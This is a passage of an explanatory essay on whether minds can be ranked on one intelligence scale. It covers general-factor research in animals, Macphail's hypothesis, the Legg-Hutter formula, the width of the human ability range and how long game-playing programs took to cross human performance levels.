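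Researchers have reported a general factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, though nobody knows whether it has the same cause in each. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports one in pigeons too. Burkart and colleagues found the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted researchers to check, especially in primates, whether the factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour.

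A later analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging. It collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of about 0.185, which means that an animal's result on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation on another. By the formula above, a general factor would account for 39% of the variation across four such tests and 27% across ten. The figure for four tests is close to the human one, even though the animal tests are much more weakly correlated than the human tests.

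The true correlation could be stronger than 0.185, because animal tests are often unreliable. An animal may do well one day and badly the next, and this randomness weakens any measured correlation. If only half the variation in each test's scores reflected lasting differences between animals, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. Testing the same animals repeatedly would show how much this randomness lowers the correlation.

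Temperament has the opposite effect, since it can make abilities look more closely related than they are. A hungry, confident animal tends to do well on every test that offers food. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs' test results but treated it as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it. The study also examined whether the factor went with a liking for exploration and new things. Even if it does, the reason is uncertain, because exploring might improve a dog's abilities over its lifetime, or an inquisitive dog might just try harder on the day. The distinction matters for octopuses too, since the ones most attracted to novelty were more likely to open a puzzle box but did not solve it any faster.

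### From individuals to species

A general factor among the members of one species doesn't establish a scale for comparing species, because species can differ in ways that members of the same species do not. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, because exercise and good health strengthen both. It doesn't follow that an ostrich, whose legs are much stronger than ours, has strong arms.

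Placing species on one scale requires evidence that species which do well in one respect also do well in others. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, argue that primate species follow this pattern. They used counts of how often researchers had reported each species using tools, inventing new behaviour and so on. Species differed most on the abilities most closely tied to a common factor, which the paper calls *G*. This is the most direct support for a single scale, at least among primates. But the counts depend on which animals scientists watch and what they choose to report, so these choices may explain some of the pattern.

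Direct tests have given less support for a single scale. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons took the same physical and social tests. A general factor could not explain the differences between the two species, which depended on the kind of task. In a study of individual chimpanzees, one factor was not enough to explain the variation either. The ravens that matched apes on quantities but had trouble with space are also hard to place on a single scale.

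Some critics think looking for a general factor is the wrong approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and say it can't show what animals' minds contain or how they evolved. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one individual's abilities are. If a mind were the only one of its kind, we could not calculate a *g* for it, however able it was. A general factor is therefore a poor basis for ranking all possible minds, even if every animal species turns out to have one.

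### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, concluding that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" (quoted in Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*). A goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee would all share the same point on the scale. He made an exception for humans because he thought only they inherit a capacity for language. His hypothesis did not cover octopuses, which are invertebrates.

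Macphail knew that some species do better than others on tests, but he thought what he called contextual variables could explain this. An animal may fail because it can't see the difference between two pictures, doesn't want the reward or can't make the required movement. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, which discusses his argument in connection with a hunting spider, explains that such a failure need not reflect a difference in intelligence. Macphail thought nobody had ruled these explanations out, so he kept "no difference" as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it.

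Most of Macphail's colleagues were unconvinced, and two of them called the hypothesis an epitaph for their field. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* notes that the field's main topics now include some that hardly anyone studied in 1985, such as planning and theory of mind in animals. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is more sympathetic to the hypothesis, arguing that many apparent differences in kind become differences of degree once researchers allow for perception, movement and motivation. It also acknowledges that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because researchers can't be sure they have made every condition suitable for every species.

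One way around this problem is to compare each species with itself. In some experiments, animals learned to sort pictures either by one feature, such as the width of the stripes, or by a combination of two. Monkeys learned the one-feature rule faster, apparently because they could attend to that feature and ignore the other. Pigeons learned both equally fast. Boredom or poor eyesight should have hurt the pigeons on both tasks, so neither easily explains why they didn't learn the one-feature rule faster. In *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) also reject the hypothesis, arguing that research on birds shows real differences in intelligence between species, and behaviour that goes beyond learning which things occur together.

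Macphail was probably wrong about the facts, but he was right to ask for better evidence. Ayumu seemed to have a better memory than university students until the students practised, and apes raised in a communicative environment did about as well as toddlers on tests that sanctuary apes had found hard. Still, the pigeon result is odd evidence for a single scale, because it suggests that monkeys and pigeons learn in different ways, which is a difference in kind, and doesn't show how far apart to put them.

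### Can a test leave out the body?

Macphail assumed that if we could subtract the effects of perception, movement and motivation, something called intelligence would be left. Other researchers still hope to isolate intelligence this way. In 2024 Zegni Triki and colleagues suggested that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar amounts of cognition, and that their brains differ in size largely because their senses and movements differ.

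Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think the subtraction is impossible. They agree that senses and movement explain much of the variation in brain size, but deny that cognition is a separate quantity. In their view, an animal's senses and body determine how it explores the world, and so what it can learn and how it knows what it has learned.

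The first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes is about half as large in a macaque as in a person, but the later visual areas are only 14% as large. These later areas also help with attention, working memory and number. If people have better working memory than macaques partly because these areas grew, it is hard to say whether the improvement was in seeing or in thinking.

In a well-known test for babies, an adult hides a toy several times at place A, then moves it to place B while the baby watches. Young babies often keep reaching for A. Psychologists have traditionally taken this as a sign that the baby lacks a stable idea of the hidden toy. But a baby that fails can pass if someone attaches weights to its arms or stands it up partway through the test. Neither change should give a baby a new idea about objects, so the failure must depend partly on how the baby reaches.

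In another experiment they cite, Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed a magic trick for three species of monkey, pretending to pass food from one hand to the other. The movement requires a thumb that can press against the fingers. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys, which can use their thumbs somewhat like this, usually fell for the trick. Marmosets, which can't, usually picked the hand that held the food. If this were an intelligence test, the marmosets would score highest because they didn't expect the thumb to do anything.

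Barton and Barrett also object that psychologists measure other species on planning, self-control, memory of past events and theory of mind because people have these abilities. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether people are "bony octopuses". Any scale built from human abilities will tend to put people at the top, and that ranking can be mistaken for a discovery.

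This last argument is convincing within limits. A test made for people can still measure something real in another animal, just as a carpenter's ruler can measure a fish. But a list of human abilities will leave out whatever an octopus does that people don't. The evidence about bodies is less decisive. The experiment with weighted babies shows that one famous test measures reaching as well as knowledge. That is a reason to improve the test, but it doesn't show that no test could separate the two.

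### When an octopus fails

Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe a 2023 meeting of specialists in people, macaques, ferrets, crows, octopuses and insects, held to discuss whether intelligence can be compared across species. They suggest that octopuses may fail some tests because experimenters are not asking them "the right questions". The tests reflect what people notice and want, and an octopus may notice and want other things. The report also gives an example of flexibility in the wild that a laboratory might miss. Common octopuses have switched to hunting at night to avoid a predator that hunts by day, but did not change their schedule when the predators nearby hunted both by day and by night.

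This explanation can excuse any failure. If success counts as evidence of intelligence and failure is blamed on the test, no result could show that octopuses lack an ability. Macphail's contextual variables have the same weakness, though he used them to argue that species are equal, while the workshop used them to argue for better tests.

Someone who favours shared tests can reply that a suspected flaw in a test can itself be tested. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues did this with the hidden-object task used on babies. Many non-primates had done badly at it, and Jelbert's team suspected that the animals had trouble following a human hand. They trained New Caledonian crows to track hands, and the crows then did much better at the task. This showed that the low scores had come partly from the test. If the crows had still failed, that explanation would have been much weaker.

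A defender of shared tests can also point out that animals with different bodies face some of the same problems. Every moving animal has to put actions in a useful order, and many have to remember something they can no longer see. Barton and Barrett accept this, and they accept calling the behaviour of distantly related animals intelligent, but they object to the assumption that similar behaviour comes from a similar process. That assumption may sometimes be right. Gogola and colleagues report that crows and primates show similar patterns of nerve activity while holding something in working memory, even though their brains have very different layouts.

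We can probably compare species fairly on particular tasks, with a lot of work on each one. The octopus maze experiments worked because the researchers built a maze for an arm and took into account what the arm could taste. But even with fair results on several tasks, we would still need a way to combine them into one scale.

### Profiles instead of ranks

One solution is not to combine them. In 2020 Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed this for consciousness, in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*. They thought it was a mistake to ask whether one species is more conscious than another, and suggested describing each species by a profile with five dimensions:

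| Dimension | What varies |
|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | how much detail the animal experiences through a given sense |
| Evaluative richness | how finely its experiences vary in being pleasant or unpleasant |
| Unity | how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view |
| Temporality | how far its experiences join up over time, including memory and planning |
| Selfhood | how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world |

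Perceptual richness needs a separate value for each sense, because an animal might have rich experiences of touch and poor ones of sight. An octopus might score high for touch but low for unity, if its arms are only loosely part of one point of view. A person would score higher for unity, but Birch and colleagues would not conclude that the person is more conscious overall. The profiles are still mostly conjecture. Researchers can measure how finely an animal distinguishes textures, but they have to assume some link between this and what the animal experiences.

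The same approach works for abilities, without any assumption about consciousness. Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds* that the Czech scientist Ivan Havel imagined an "intelligence space" with a separate axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have a numerical scale, some would only rank minds, and some would have two values, for abilities that a mind either has or lacks. This allows for the sudden jumps that Sloman thought were common among minds.

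Profiles still allow some rankings. If one mind does at least as well as another on every dimension and better on at least one, it is reasonable to call it more capable. If each does better at something, the profiles alone don't put either one on top. Clear rankings become rare as the number of dimensions grows. Take two minds at random and suppose that each is equally likely to come out ahead on any dimension, independently of the others. The chance that one of them wins on all *n* dimensions is

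2 × (1/2)^*n*

When two minds are compared on one dimension, one of them always scores higher. If the dimensions are independent and either mind is equally likely to lead on each, the chance that one mind leads on all of them is 25% with three dimensions and about 0.2% with ten. That chance is higher if a general factor, *g*, links the dimensions. The evidence about *g* therefore matters here, because a single scale loses less information when abilities are more closely correlated.

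In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) uses only two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is low on both. He calls the region of highly conscious minds that are not at all like humans the "void of inscrutability", and says that nothing belongs there. He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that words get their meaning from everyday use. We learn to call something conscious by sharing a world with it, so Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" would not apply to a being we could find no way to interact with, however complicated its behaviour.

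He puts conversational AI systems at the edge of this void. They use language much as people do, but they have no body and no shared ancestry with us, so in other respects he finds them stranger than a bee or an octopus. He admits that the diagram is philosophically dubious and purely rhetorical in purpose.

The region is empty because of Shanahan's view of how the word "conscious" works, not because such minds have been shown to be impossible. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is a fact independent of our words could put something there. Neither axis measures capability. Shanahan says a being he would place near the brick might be far from it on a third axis, for complexity. Human-likeness puts people at one end by definition, and it can't show whether two very unhuman minds resemble each other.

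### A formula that gives every mind a score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, took the opposite approach and proposed a single score for any possible mind. They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, which Gogola and colleagues also adopted: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned this into mathematics:

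*Υ* = Σ 2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(*e*)

The sum covers every environment *e* that a computer program could simulate. *V*(*e*) is the total reward the mind can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*e*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

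The formula has no terms for brains, bodies or human abilities, so it seems to avoid Barton and Barrett's complaint. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. But the weights have a more basic problem, which we can show with two imaginary minds.

Suppose there are only two environments. In one, a mind finds food by feeling for the right texture, and in the other by remembering a location. Mind A is good at textures and hopeless at locations, while Mind B is fair at textures and good at locations. If the texture environment takes 1 bit to describe and the location environment takes 3, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. If we swap the description lengths, the weights swap too.

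| | Reward for textures | Reward for locations | Score if textures are simpler | Score if locations are simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Mind B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Mind A scores higher with the original weights and Mind B scores higher after the swap, although neither mind has changed. With these rewards, Mind A scores higher only if textures have more than twice the weight of locations, which happens when the texture environment is more than one bit simpler.

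The complexities can change because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for textures can describe the texture environment briefly, and one with a command for maps can do the same for locations. The difference in length between any two general-purpose languages has a fixed limit, so it matters little for very complex environments. But simple environments count most toward the score, and a difference of a few bits can change which of them is simpler. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that any strategy a computer could follow can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the right language is chosen.

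Such a language might have to be very contrived, and it would be sensible to refuse to use it. But refusing requires a judgement about which environments matter, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. The score is most trustworthy when one mind does better than another in every environment, because then no choice of weights can reverse their order, but in that case we can already see the order from their two profiles.

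### How small is a small part?

The claim that human minds fill only a small part of the range of possible minds has the same problem. Estimating how much of the range they fill requires a way to measure the whole range, and different measures give very different answers.

The simplest measure is to count designs. Yudkowsky's essay on the site Read the Sequences considers every mind that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. There are more than 2 to the power of a trillion bit strings within that limit, a number with about 300 billion digits. Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived, a 12-digit number, so the human share by this count is practically zero.

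Yudkowsky used the count to warn against generalising about minds, because any claim about all of them has so many chances to be false. Many chances don't guarantee a counterexample, though. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so none of the trillion-bit programs can do it, however many there are. The count is a good reason for caution, but we still have to ask whether anything prevents a particular kind of mind from existing.

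Counting possible designs can't show whether human minds are unusually alike, because almost every recognisable kind of mind would make up a negligible share of the total. Any group of trillion-bit designs that have to agree on just 40 particular bits makes up less than a trillionth of all such designs. Dogs would also get a share close to zero, as Yampolskiy points out, and so would all animals put together.

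Most of the designs in the count are also useless, because a random string of bits is far more likely to crash a computer than to produce a mind. Yampolskiy imagines treating each whole number in turn as a program and keeping those that turn out to be minds. But Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general procedure for recognising them. He suggests a time limit on each check, which would ensure that the check finishes but might misclassify some programs. Nobody knows what fraction of the trillion-bit strings would turn out to be minds.

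Many of the survivors would be near-duplicates. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with one that has a favourite number, then repeatedly copying the latest mind and adding one to its number. In a second proof, each new mind waits a nanosecond longer than the last after every step of its thinking. Both proofs work if we accept his rule that any difference in knowledge or design makes a different mind. But people who say that possible minds vary hugely usually mean larger differences than these.

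The share also depends on whether we count duplicates. Suppose a computer stops reading a program when it reaches an end marker. Adding meaningless bits after the marker then doesn't change what the program does. A mind that needs a million bits has vastly more of these padded copies among the trillion-bit strings than a mind that needs two million. Short designs therefore take up most of the space if we count strings, but they lose this advantage if we count each distinct behaviour once.

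Counting possible minds can't show that most of them are more intelligent than human ones. *Artificial Fun* (2016) draws that conclusion by treating minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms and noting that people can perform only a limited number of them. But Yampolskiy's delays turn any mind into an endless series of slower ones, so the same kind of reasoning would also show that most possible minds are slower than people. With infinitely many minds on each side, which side has the majority depends on the order in which we list them.

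### Half of everything, and a thousandth of the whole

Measuring dimensions instead of counting designs avoids the padding and the favourite numbers. Suppose that minds vary on ten independent dimensions and that humans span half the possible range on each. The human share of the total volume is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. Someone could truthfully say that humans cover half the range of every ability, and someone else could truthfully say that they fill a thousandth of the space. With three dimensions the share would be 12.5%. Even if humans spanned 90% of every dimension, they would fill only about 35% of a ten-dimensional space and less than 0.003% of a hundred-dimensional one. Splitting "memory" into memory for faces, places and sounds makes the human share smaller without any change in what people can do.

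The choice of scale also affects how much of each dimension people seem to cover. If the slowest possible mind performed 1 operation per second and the fastest 100, and people ranged from 1 to 10, people would cover about 9% of the range on an ordinary scale but half of it on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length. Both scales are standard in science. Nobody knows the upper limit of most such ranges, so for real minds either fraction would be a guess.

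The ten-dimensional figure also depends on the dimensions being independent. If all ten abilities rose and fell together perfectly among possible minds, there would be only one dimension, and humans would cover half of it instead of a thousandth. Evidence for a general factor would therefore raise the estimate of the human share. But researchers have measured these correlations only among living animals, mostly within single species, and evolution may have linked abilities that a different kind of mind could have separately.

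## How wide is the human range?

How much of the space of possible minds humans occupy also depends on how much people differ from each other. Some writers conclude that people are nearly identical because human brains share the same plan. Others conclude from chess ratings or research output that people differ enormously.

### One plan for every brain

Yudkowsky's argument that sexual reproduction keeps human brains alike comes largely from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, asked how people could share one human nature when each person's genes are unique. Their answer starts from how machines work. A car runs equally well with a radiator hose of any colour, and a slightly worse part makes it run slightly worse. But a radically redesigned part stops the engine unless the other parts change to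 match.

Engineers can change many parts at once. Mutations are random, so they almost never produce a matching set of changes, and sexual reproduction would soon break up the set anyway. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a mental ability that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10% of people. The chance that one person has all six is

0.1⁶ = 1/1,000,000

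If an ability requires six genes, and 10% of people carry each one independently, only one person in a million has all six. An ability that rare does almost nothing to help its genes spread. If 99% of people carried each gene, about 94% would have all six. Complicated machinery can therefore build up only as the genes behind it become nearly universal.

Almost everyone has two lungs and a pancreas in the usual places, though no two stomachs are exactly the same size and shape. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of minds. They think people can inherit more or less of a trait, but not a fundamentally different mental design, and that most inherited differences in personality are random noise or side effects of the body's defences against parasites. They compare people to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that thrive in the wooden house can't eat the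 other two, but people can live in all three in the same way. Similarly, people's proteins vary enough to hinder a germ that has adapted to someone else, but the organs made from those proteins work alike.

Yudkowsky overstates the case when he says that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal". One reader replied that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population has the partner gene it needs, provided it does no harm without that partner. Its advantage is then a fifth of what it would be if everyone had the partner. Some species also have several inherited designs. Male ruffs, which are wading birds, come in three types that differ in plumage and courtship. The genes responsible lie together on a stretch of chromosome that parents pass on as a block, so reproduction does not shuffle them. Apart from the two sexes, which Yudkowsky allows as an exception, nobody has found a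 block of genes that divides people into different types of mind.

The argument is therefore good evidence that people differ little in kind, but much weaker evidence about how much they differ in ability. Tooby and Cosmides allow differences of degree without setting a limit on them, and a tiny genetic difference can have a huge effect. Children with phenylketonuria, for example, have faults in a single gene and usually develop a severe intellectual disability unless they follow a special diet.

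### Differences that nobody noticed

People can also think quite differently without anyone realising. In 1880 Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe what they saw. Some of the scientists he asked had always assumed that the "mind's eye" was a figure of speech. In 2015 Adam Zeman and colleagues coined the term "aphantasia" for the lack of mental imagery. Around 1% of people report having no mental imagery, and a few per cent more say theirs is very faint.

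Two people might have the same experience and describe it differently, so researchers have looked for signs that do not depend on description. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues measured people's pupils while they imagined bright and dark shapes. Most people's pupils were smaller when they imagined the bright shapes, as happens when people see bright shapes. People with aphantasia showed no such difference, although their pupils reacted normally to real shapes.

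Face blindness can be just as hard to spot. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay mentioned an estimate that 2% of people have it, many of them undetected because they have found ways to hide the problem. They may recognise friends by voice, hair or walk.

These differences are easy to miss because people can reach the same result in different ways. Ed Catmull, who co-founded the animation studio Pixar, has aphantasia, and it evidently did not stop him from working with pictures. A test that counts only right answers would miss this kind of difference. People may therefore vary more in kind than their shared brain plan suggests, though still far less than a person differs from an octopus.

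### The "village idiot" and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008, Yudkowsky used the shared brain plan to argue that human intelligence spans a narrow range. One diagram shows what he considers the everyday view, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. A second diagram adds a mouse and a chimpanzee and places all four near the left end of a line that continues far to the right, with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. Yudkowsky reasoned that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Einstein's advantage can have come only from minor "engine tweaks".

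Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had pictured a computer the size of Jupiter at that end of the line. He admitted that this picture came from science fiction, which is not evidence.

The diagram has no units, so it is hard to say what would prove either of them right. Yudkowsky's argument is about the distance between brain designs, but the line is supposed to show intelligence. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, shows that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast. A brain-dead person may also have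 almost the same brain architecture as a healthy one.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, found that the same numbers can make the gap between chimpanzees and people look larger or smaller than the gap between mice and chimpanzees. He used the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which he put at about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 points, against 2). A better measure than EQ would raise the same problem.

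Alexander also imagined a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale every person is still cleverer than every chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. He made up the numbers to show that such a scale is possible, and was shocked that it might be right.

### Twice as good, or ten times?

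Long before this, David Wechsler, the psychologist behind some of the most widely used intelligence tests, had tried to measure the human range. In *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler (1935) came to think it was surprisingly narrow, although he began with Einstein, Pasteur and Shakespeare, beside whom the range of human ability "appears well nigh limitless" (quoted in a journal's review of the book). On measures with a natural zero, such as running speed, the best person in a thousand usually did only two or three times as well as the worst.

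Such ratios depend on what we count. Suppose one person can repeat a string of four digits after hearing it once, and another can repeat eight. The second person remembers twice as many digits. But there are 10,000 possible strings of four digits and 100 million of eight, so by that count the second person can distinguish 10,000 times as many possibilities. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't tell from the test which one measures memory.

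Wechsler compared mental capacity with the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. If intelligence were a quantity like that, it would make sense to ask whether one person has twice as much as another. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Turkheimer disagrees with treating intelligence as a capacity, though he considers Wechsler's chapter a turning point in the history of IQ testing. Unless we assume that intelligence is such a quantity, ratios between people's results describe performance on particular tests and can't be combined into a ratio for minds.

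Differences in what people produce are often much larger than Wechsler's ratios. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often published at least ten times as much as the least productive. Some people claim a similar difference between programmers, though others dispute it. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. All these people were good enough to enter their field, so the range in the whole population must be wider.

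Shockley himself had an explanation that doesn't require researchers to differ so much. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a result, write it up and so on. If success depends on eight such factors multiplied together, a researcher who is 50% better at each one will publish

1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much. Equipment, colleagues and years of training add to the difference. The Putnam result also depends on the questions, which are all very hard. An easier exam would put the same students close together near the top.

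It would be more useful to give people and animals the same task and count the trials they need to learn it. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, and chimpanzees needed 1,310. Children aged four to six needed 760, and the fastest people needed 138. The gap between the children and the fastest people was slightly larger than the gap between the children and the chimpanzees. This result fits Hofstadter's picture better than Yudkowsky's, but it comes from only one task. The comparison also mixes age with ability, because a slow four-year-old may become a fast adult.

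### What a chess rating means

Chess gives one of the clearest measures of a wide human range. Players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest that anyone had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in May 2014. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, the weaker player's expected score is

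*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Difference in rating | Weaker player's expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 |

For a difference of 2,000 points, the formula gives 10^(2,000/400), or 100,000, so the weaker player can expect about one win, or two draws, in 100,000 games. Nobody has played enough of these games to check. The formula works best for players of similar strength, and a beginner might never even draw against Carlsen.

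This does not make Carlsen's mind 100,000 times better than a beginner's, because a chess game can turn many small advantages into an almost certain win. Suppose two people play a simpler game for 10,000 points, and one has a 51% chance of winning each point. That player will win the match about 98% of the time, even though the players are almost equal on any single point.

Part of the gap in chess ratings between a beginner and a champion also comes from practice. Carlsen's rating was only a little over 2,000 when he was ten, so he gained some 800 points with the same genes.

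### Why IQ gives no distances

An IQ score comes from many kinds of question and has a standard scale, but it only shows a person's rank. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and assign scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who does better than about 98% of the sample gets 130.

Suppose three people solve 20, 21 and 40 puzzles. If the middle person had solved 39 instead, and everyone in the sample had kept the same rank, all three would have the same IQs as before, even though the middle person's score would now be close to the highest of the three rather than the lowest. Test makers chose the shape of the bell curve, so it can't show whether the cleverest people are slightly or vastly better than average.

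IQ scores don't measure how many times cleverer one person is than another. The top score among eight billion people would be about 195, and people sometimes infer from this that the cleverest person alive can be only about twice as clever as the average. But someone with an IQ of 195 is not twice as clever as someone with an IQ of 97.5, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. IQ also lacks the equal-sized units that the Celsius scale has.

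### Harmful mutations

Even if people do differ widely in ability, engineers who could build an ordinary mind would not necessarily need much more work to build an exceptional one, as AI Impacts explains.

Each child is born with several dozen new mutations. Most do nothing, but a few do slight harm, and natural selection removes them slowly. If each person acquires *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving children by a fraction *s*, the average number that people carry settles at about

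*n* = *U* / *s*

If each person is born with one new harmful mutation, and each mutation reduces reproductive success by 1%, people will carry an average of 100 harmful mutations. In the simplest model, about 95% of people would carry between 80 and 120. If each mutation makes the brain work slightly worse, people will differ in ability even though they all have the same brain plan.

The formula doesn't measure how hard it would be to design a better brain. The spread would be the same whether a species' brains were almost perfect or easy for an engineer to improve. AI Impacts compares the brain to a machine that anyone can make worse by breaking a part at random. That doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it.

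Because of mutations, we can't conclude from the large differences between people that machines will take a long time to get from ordinary to exceptional ability, or from the similarity of people's brains that machines will get there quickly. Knowing what causes the differences would help. For example, if people became much cleverer when their brains used more energy, this would suggest that giving a machine more computing power would make it cleverer too.

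Alexander thinks mutations explain why people vary but not the main puzzle, which is why the difference between an average person and Einstein should look large compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person.

### How long machines took to cross the range

The history of AI gives more direct evidence about how quickly programs cross the human range. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) found that in most of the games she examined, programs improved gradually over decades from the level of human beginners to that of champions. She and her colleagues at AI Impacts later studied several tasks in more detail.

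| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | level with the champion, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| Backgammon | – | – | about 20 years |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| Identifying photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

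The figures for StarCraft, a computer strategy game, and for photographs come from AI Impacts (2020). The time for chess depends on where one starts and stops. It is often given as about 40 years, which fits a rise from 1,300 to 2,800 points, or the period from the 1957 program to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts uses a later end date, 2006, when a program's rating passed the highest human rating, because one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the better player overall. The start is less certain, because the 1957 program's rating of 800 comes from a book that doesn't give its source. The records in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* start later, with a program rated 1,631 in 1984, and have programs passing human level by 2005, so even the upper part of the climb took about two decades.

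The draughts dates are weaker still, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* acknowledges. Its evidence that a 1956 program could match a beginner includes the effect of a demonstration on IBM's share price. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the best player in history, before he withdrew because he had cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which did not play in tournaments against people. But correcting the dates would not shrink any of these crossings to a few months.

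It is less clear what the long crossings show about minds, because the time depends on how fast the programs were improving as well as on how far they had to go. Grace noted that chess programs of the time gained only 30 to 60 points each time the hardware doubled in power. At 50 points per doubling, a program needs 40 doublings to gain 2,000 points. Her very rough estimate for people was 300 points for a brain of twice the size, and at that rate a program would need only about seven doublings. The estimate extends the weak link between brain volume and test scores far beyond the people measured, so it could easily be wrong. But it shows that a different method might cross the same range several times faster.

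This later happened in chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself, and surpassed one of the strongest existing programs after about four hours of training. It must have passed through the whole human range on the way. Chess programs took 49 years to cross that range, counting from the first beginner-level program, while AlphaZero took at most about four hours. The shorter time leaves out the decades of research that made such training possible and the thousands of specialised chips that ran it.

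Beginners may also be very close to the bottom of the scale in chess. The 1957 program, the first that could play a complete game, seems to have played about as well as a human beginner. Alexander compared people learning chess to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is absurdly slow. Human brains evolved for other things, and a beginner may likewise be using only a tiny part of the brain's power to play chess. This would make the human range in chess much wider than the range in activities the brain evolved for. Alexander saw a problem with this explanation, because driving relies on seeing and moving, which the brain did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

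### Faster crossings in mathematics

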